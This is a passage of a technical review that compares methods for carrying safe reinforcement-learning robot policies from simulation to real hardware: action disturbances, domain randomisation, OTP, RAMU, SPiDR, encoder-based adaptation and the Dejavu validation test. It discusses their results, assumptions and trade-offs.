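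Ten runs without a fall are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 26%. Showing at the same level that a robot falls in fewer than 5% of runs would take 59 runs in a row without a fall. Counting falls also differs from checking a cost budget, because it leaves out less dramatic harm, such as touching an obstacle or straining a joint, that a cost function could include. As and colleagues measured such costs on real robots, but their method does not disturb the agent's actions.

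## How action disturbances compare with other routes to safe transfer

Zubia and colleagues compared disturbed guides with undisturbed ones, but not with other ways of making an agent safe under changed physics. James Queeney and colleagues made such a comparison in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*. They added several robust methods in turn to one constrained learning algorithm, changed the simulated robots' bodies, and measured reward and safety cost.

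They implemented action disturbances with the PR-MDP, using an adversary that maximises cost instead of minimising reward. They used the settings Tessler and colleagues chose on Hopper, an α of 0.1 and one adversary update per ten agent updates. They also tried an α of 0.05.

### The rival methods in that test

With domain randomisation, only the average cost across all versions of the simulator has to stay within budget. If the budget is 8, a policy with a cost of 2 in half of the versions and 14 in the rest meets the constraint, even though it is unsafe in the versions where its cost is 14.

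Optimal transport perturbations (OTP) use a single simulator and alter the recorded data afterwards. When the robot has moved from state s to state s′, a small neural network replaces s′ in the learning target with

s + (1 + δ)(s′ − s),

where δ is a separate percentage change for each state variable. One network looks for changes that lower the future reward, and another looks for changes that raise the future cost. The robot itself never experiences these changes. In the experiments, δ was limited to about 2% on average and 4% at most.

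A positive δ makes the robot respond more strongly than in the simulator, as a lighter robot would, which action disturbances can't fully imitate. But the formula only stretches or shrinks movements that occurred. If the robot drives straight ahead, its sideways movement stays zero for any δ, so this version of OTP doesn't prepare the agent for a sideways slip.

Risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU), an earlier method by Queeney and Benosman, assumes a probability distribution over altered dynamics and gives bad outcomes extra weight. Suppose five altered versions of a step lead to future costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average is 4 and the worst case is 10. A risk-averse agent would plan for a cost in between, such as 7, the average of the worst two.

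### Reward and cost on changed bodies

The five tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with both a two-legged and a four-legged robot. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the budget was 100 per 1,000-step episode, so a policy could count as safe even if a tenth of its steps were unsafe. Queeney and colleagues trained five policies per task with each method. They then changed the pole's length by up to 25%, the length of the two-legged robot's torso by up to two thirds, and the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to half. The table gives reward and cost relative to ordinary constrained training.

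| Training | Test cases within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PR-MDP, α = 0.05 | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| PR-MDP, α = 0.1 | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

With α at 0.1, the PR-MDP, which trains agents with action disturbances, had the highest share of safe test cases and the lowest cost, though neither figure differed significantly from OTP's. It was the only robust method to earn less reward than ordinary training, and its reward was significantly below OTP's. Halving α recovered the reward but reduced safety.

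The two PR-MDP rows also help test whether stronger disturbances make an agent safer. With five policies for each of five tasks, doubling α reduced the relative cost from 0.48 to 0.28. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the results from Zubia and colleagues, who trained only one guide per setting and got erratic results. However, it covers only two values of α, and each policy contributes many test cases that tend to succeed or fail together.

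The adversary was most successful on the four-legged robot, where its policies had almost no safety cost. OTP was safer on the other three tasks. This roughly fits control theory, because the four-legged tests changed a mass while the others changed a length, and a change of mass is more often matched. But the tests that changed a mass also used a different robot from those that changed a length, so the robot may explain the difference just as well.

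Neither method's guarantee seems to explain its results. The PR-MDP's uncertainty set excludes every robot that is consistently heavier. For OTP, a point mass 1.5 times as heavy gains a third less speed per step, a much larger change than the 4% that the networks could make. Both methods probably taught agents to be more cautious in general, which happened to be enough for safe transfer.

Domain randomisation earned the most reward, but its safety depended on choosing the right parameters to vary, a choice the PR-MDP did not require. When the simulator varied the property that would later change, over the middle half of the tested range, 76% of test cases were safe. When it varied another property, such as the pole's mass instead of its length, 55% were safe, barely more than with ordinary training.

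The results also depend on the constrained learning algorithm. With a Lagrangian algorithm, ordinary training was safe in 62% of cases and OTP in 92%. Queeney and colleagues didn't repeat the PR-MDP runs with this algorithm, so PR-MDP was shown to perform similarly to OTP only with the original one.

One objection is that the adversary causes accidents during training. Even on the four-legged robot, where the finished policies had almost no safety cost, PR-MDP training had the highest safety cost of all the methods. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but it rules the method out for an agent that has to learn on real equipment. Planning for disturbances without executing them would avoid the problem, but this worked well only in the NR-MDP.

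### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, starts from domain randomisation and makes the agent avoid situations that the simulator can't predict reliably. At every training step, it asks n randomised simulators for the next state. It then replaces the cost c with

c(s, a) + λv(s, a),

where v is the variance of the n predictions, summed over all the state variables, and λ here is a fixed weight, not the price on cost from constrained training.

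For a point mass of uncertain weight, the simulators all make the same prediction at zero throttle, and their disagreement grows with the square of the command, so halving the throttle cuts the penalty to a quarter. The agent therefore learns to drive more gently, which helps whether the real robot is heavier or lighter. In a simulated cart and pole, As and colleagues saw the same pattern, where the disagreement v was larger for stronger commands and peaked when the pole was nearly upright. On the real race car, this slower driving also prevented overshooting.

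Their safety theorem is about an ideal penalty:

γL/(1 − γ) × the largest distance between the real dynamics and any simulated one,

where L is the sensitivity of future cost to the state. A policy that stays within budget with this penalty added is also within budget on the real robot. Nobody can calculate the penalty without knowing the real dynamics, so SPiDR uses λv in its place. As and colleagues show that v bounds the true distance only up to an extra term for the mismatch between the simulators and reality. That result also assumes a finite KL divergence between each simulator's predictions and the average over all simulators. If the simulators have no randomness of their own and their parameters vary continuously, the divergence is infinite wherever the parameters affect the outcome.

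The penalty is least useful when every simulator is wrong in the same way. In the three-state example that As and colleagues use to argue against domain randomisation, all the simulators have identical dynamics, so their predictions differ only by chance. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the variance of these predictions is 0.2475 for the unsafe action and 0.25 for the safe one. SPiDR chooses the safe action every time only if λ is exactly 1.8. With a smaller λ, the best policy still sometimes takes the unsafe action, and with a larger λ, no policy meets the budget.

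In practice SPiDR did much better than this example suggests. It met the safety constraint on six simulated tasks in which the physics changed after training. In one, the agent learned to drive with a simple car model and was then tested in a model with realistic tyre forces. SPiDR was the only method to meet the constraint there. Plain domain randomisation remained unsafe even with a wider range of throttle strengths in training. On the Go1 robot, SPiDR completed all its trials without a fall, and it also met the constraint with a second learning algorithm, PPO.

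The extra computation is small. Eight simulators were enough for safety on three tasks, and using up to 32 added little training time. Choosing λ is harder. To set it, As and colleagues first pick a range in which the penalty is about as large as the cost. They then try the highest value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost approaches the budget. Every trial is safe if the first value is high enough, but the designer has to judge in advance whether it is.

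SPiDR and a cost-maximising adversary make an agent cautious in different places. SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators even where it is harmless, such as when a robot slides across a wide empty floor. An adversary cannot raise the cost there because there is nothing to hit, so the agent can drive normally. Beside a hazard, the adversary can exploit even a small deviation, whereas SPiDR adds little penalty if the simulators agree. However, SPiDR can account for sideways slip if the simulators vary friction, while an adversary that controls only throttle and steering cannot produce that slip.

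As and colleagues did not test action disturbances, so their method, SPiDR, can be compared with action disturbances only indirectly, through RAMU. In the study by Queeney and colleagues, training with action disturbances (the PR-MDP at α = 0.1) was safe more often than RAMU. SPiDR performed about as well as RAMU on simulated tasks from the same benchmark, but far better on the race car and the Go1. These results don't settle which method is safer, but the Go1 result raises a concern about action disturbances. As and colleagues suspect that RAMU failed on the Go1 because its training did not vary the dynamics, and training with only action disturbances doesn't vary them either. Still, Campanaro and colleagues got real four-legged robots to walk after training with random joint torques.

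### Adapting after arrival

An agent trained by any of these methods usually follows the same policy in every environment. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves a limit on such agents. Suppose two environments share a state in which each calls for a different action, and the wrong choice loses at least δ in expected return. (This δ is neither the robustness radius nor OTP's percentage.) An agent that picks the first action with probability q loses at least (1 − q)δ in one environment and qδ in the other. For any q, at least one of these losses is δ/2 or more, and more training data doesn't lower that bound.

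Their remedy is to let the agent identify its environment. During training in varied simulators, an encoder network summarises recorded steps in a few numbers, z, which the policy receives along with the state. The encoder produces a bell-shaped distribution over z for each step and multiplies these distributions together to get its estimate. If the steps are equally informative, 100 of them reduce the uncertainty to a tenth of that from one step. But steps from the same episode resemble each other, so the estimate may be less certain than this calculation suggests.

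The agent also learns the whole distribution of future costs instead of only the average. It can therefore give extra weight to bad outcomes while its estimate of z is poor, and reduce that weight as it learns more about the environment.

This approach can be less cautious in the long run than action disturbances, because the agent needn't prepare for every possible environment at once. But it needs a simulator with adjustable physics, and the encoder's estimates may be wrong in an environment unlike any in training. The agent must also take steps in the target environment before it can adapt, which carries some risk. Gao and colleagues broke two robots while recording data for their learned action correction. With action disturbances, whatever protection the training provides is there from the first step. Zubia and colleagues combine the two approaches by using the guide, trained with disturbances,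 to limit the damage while the student adapts.

### Testing a policy before it is used

All the methods so far are designed to produce a safe policy, but none confirms that a particular policy is safe on a particular robot. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a test for this, called Dejavu. The test assumes that a safe policy is already running in the target environment and that someone has trained a replacement, the candidate, in simulation.

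1. The current policy runs as usual, and the program records its actions and costs.
2. For each recorded step, the program divides the probability that the candidate would have chosen the action by the probability that the current policy had of choosing it. It multiplies these ratios from the start of the episode to give the step's weight.
3. The weighted costs have the same average as the candidate's own costs would have, so they estimate its expected cost without running it.
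4. The program calculates an upper confidence bound on that cost. If the bound is within budget, the candidate takes over. If not, the program collects more episodes or rejects the candidate.

The bound remains valid however often the program checks it. To allow for an unlimited series of candidate policies, Tangri and Calliess divide a fixed error probability among the tests, giving each test a smaller share than the last. In their experiments, this probability was 7.5%, and they allowed another 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe. The chance of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds its budget is then at most 10%. This holds however poor the simulator is, because all the evidence comes from the target environment.

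The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The cost of a step has a known upper limit.
- The weights also have a known upper limit.
- Nobody trains or selects the candidate using the data that will test it.
- The first policy is safe, or its own recorded costs have shown that it is at the chosen confidence level.
- Episodes are independent, and the target environment doesn't change.

The limit on the weights is the most restrictive. If the candidate is 20% more likely than the current policy to choose each recorded action, the weight is about 6 after 10 steps and over 80 million after 100. The program caps large weights, which can make the candidate look safer than it is, so the candidate has to behave much like the current policy. The current policy must also choose its actions at random. DDPG policies are deterministic, so the test can't use them unless the designer adds noise.

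The test also needs a lot of data. Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of episodes before a candidate passes is at least

2 ln(1/α_k) × Γ/s,

where α_k is the error probability allowed for the test, s is the amount by which the candidate's cost is below the budget, and Γ is roughly the largest possible weighted cost minus the budget. Take a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a weight cap of 10 and a budget of 5. With the 1.9% error probability of the first test in their experiments, a candidate whose true cost is 4 needs at least 7,900 episodes on average. One with a cost of 1 needs about 2,000.

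Training with action disturbances could make a candidate policy easier to approve, because it is meant to leave a margin below the budget. It could also make approval harder, because a policy that has learned to take wide detours differs more from the one it would replace. Tangri and Calliess allow candidates from any training method, but none of the four methods they compare uses action disturbances.

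Tangri and Calliess ran those comparisons on three simulated tasks with 20 training runs each, using a second simulator as the target environment. In one task, a point robot had to avoid hazards, much like the robot Zubia and colleagues used. Dejavu and SPiDR both stayed safe on all three tasks, and Dejavu earned more reward. On the two larger tasks, Dejavu used up to 10 million steps of data from the target environment. SPiDR trained without such data, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty separately for each target environment.

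Dejavu can't be used to approve the first policy in a new environment, because it needs data from a policy that already works there. A guide trained with action disturbances might provide that data if it chooses its actions at random and its own trial runs are safe.

### Choosing between the routes

| Route | What the designer supplies | Simulator | Changes covered | Guarantee in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
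| Action disturbances | α | One, fixed | Those that some command could imitate | None for most changes in physics |
| Domain randomisation | Physical parameters and their ranges | Adjustable | Those in the ranges, on average | None |
| SPiDR | Ranges and a penalty weight | Adjustable | Those on which the simulators disagree | Safe if the penalty is large enough |
| OTP | A distance measure and a radius | One, fixed | Any within the radius | Safe within the radius if training succeeds |
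| RAMU | A distribution of changes and a risk level | One, fixed | Likely changes, with more weight on bad ones | Weaker than OTP's |
| Adaptation with an encoder | Ranges, then data from the target | Adjustable | Those similar to the training environments | A cost bound under the method's own assumptions |
| Dejavu | A safe policy and its data from the target | Any | Any, if the target then stays the same | A limit on the chance of ever using an unsafe policy |

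The main advantage of action disturbances is convenience. The designer sets one main number and needs neither a list of physical parameters nor a simulator that can vary them. That number may not need much tuning. Tessler and colleagues chose an α of 0.1 based on reward on Hopper, and the same value gave the best safety figures in a comparison by Queeney and colleagues, which used other robots and a different objective. The method is also easy to add to an existing program, especially in its random form, which needs no second policy.

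One drawback of action disturbances is that α, unlike a mass or friction coefficient, is not a physical quantity that engineers can measure. If they know that a robot will carry up to 5 kg, they can put that range directly into domain randomisation or SPiDR, but they would have to guess the matching α. Action disturbances also leave out changes that no motor command could imitate, and the stronger setting lowered reward somewhat. SPiDR has kept two real machines within a cost budget, while no comparable hardware result exists for action disturbances.

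SPiDR is therefore the better-supported choice for a designer who has an adjustable simulator and a fair idea of what will change. Action disturbances make more sense when the simulator is fixed or the likely changes are unknown, and OTP is the closest alternative to them. A designer can also combine action disturbances with SPiDR, since the disturbances change the action and SPiDR changes the cost. Training the same robot with each method alone and with both together would provide the missing direct comparison.
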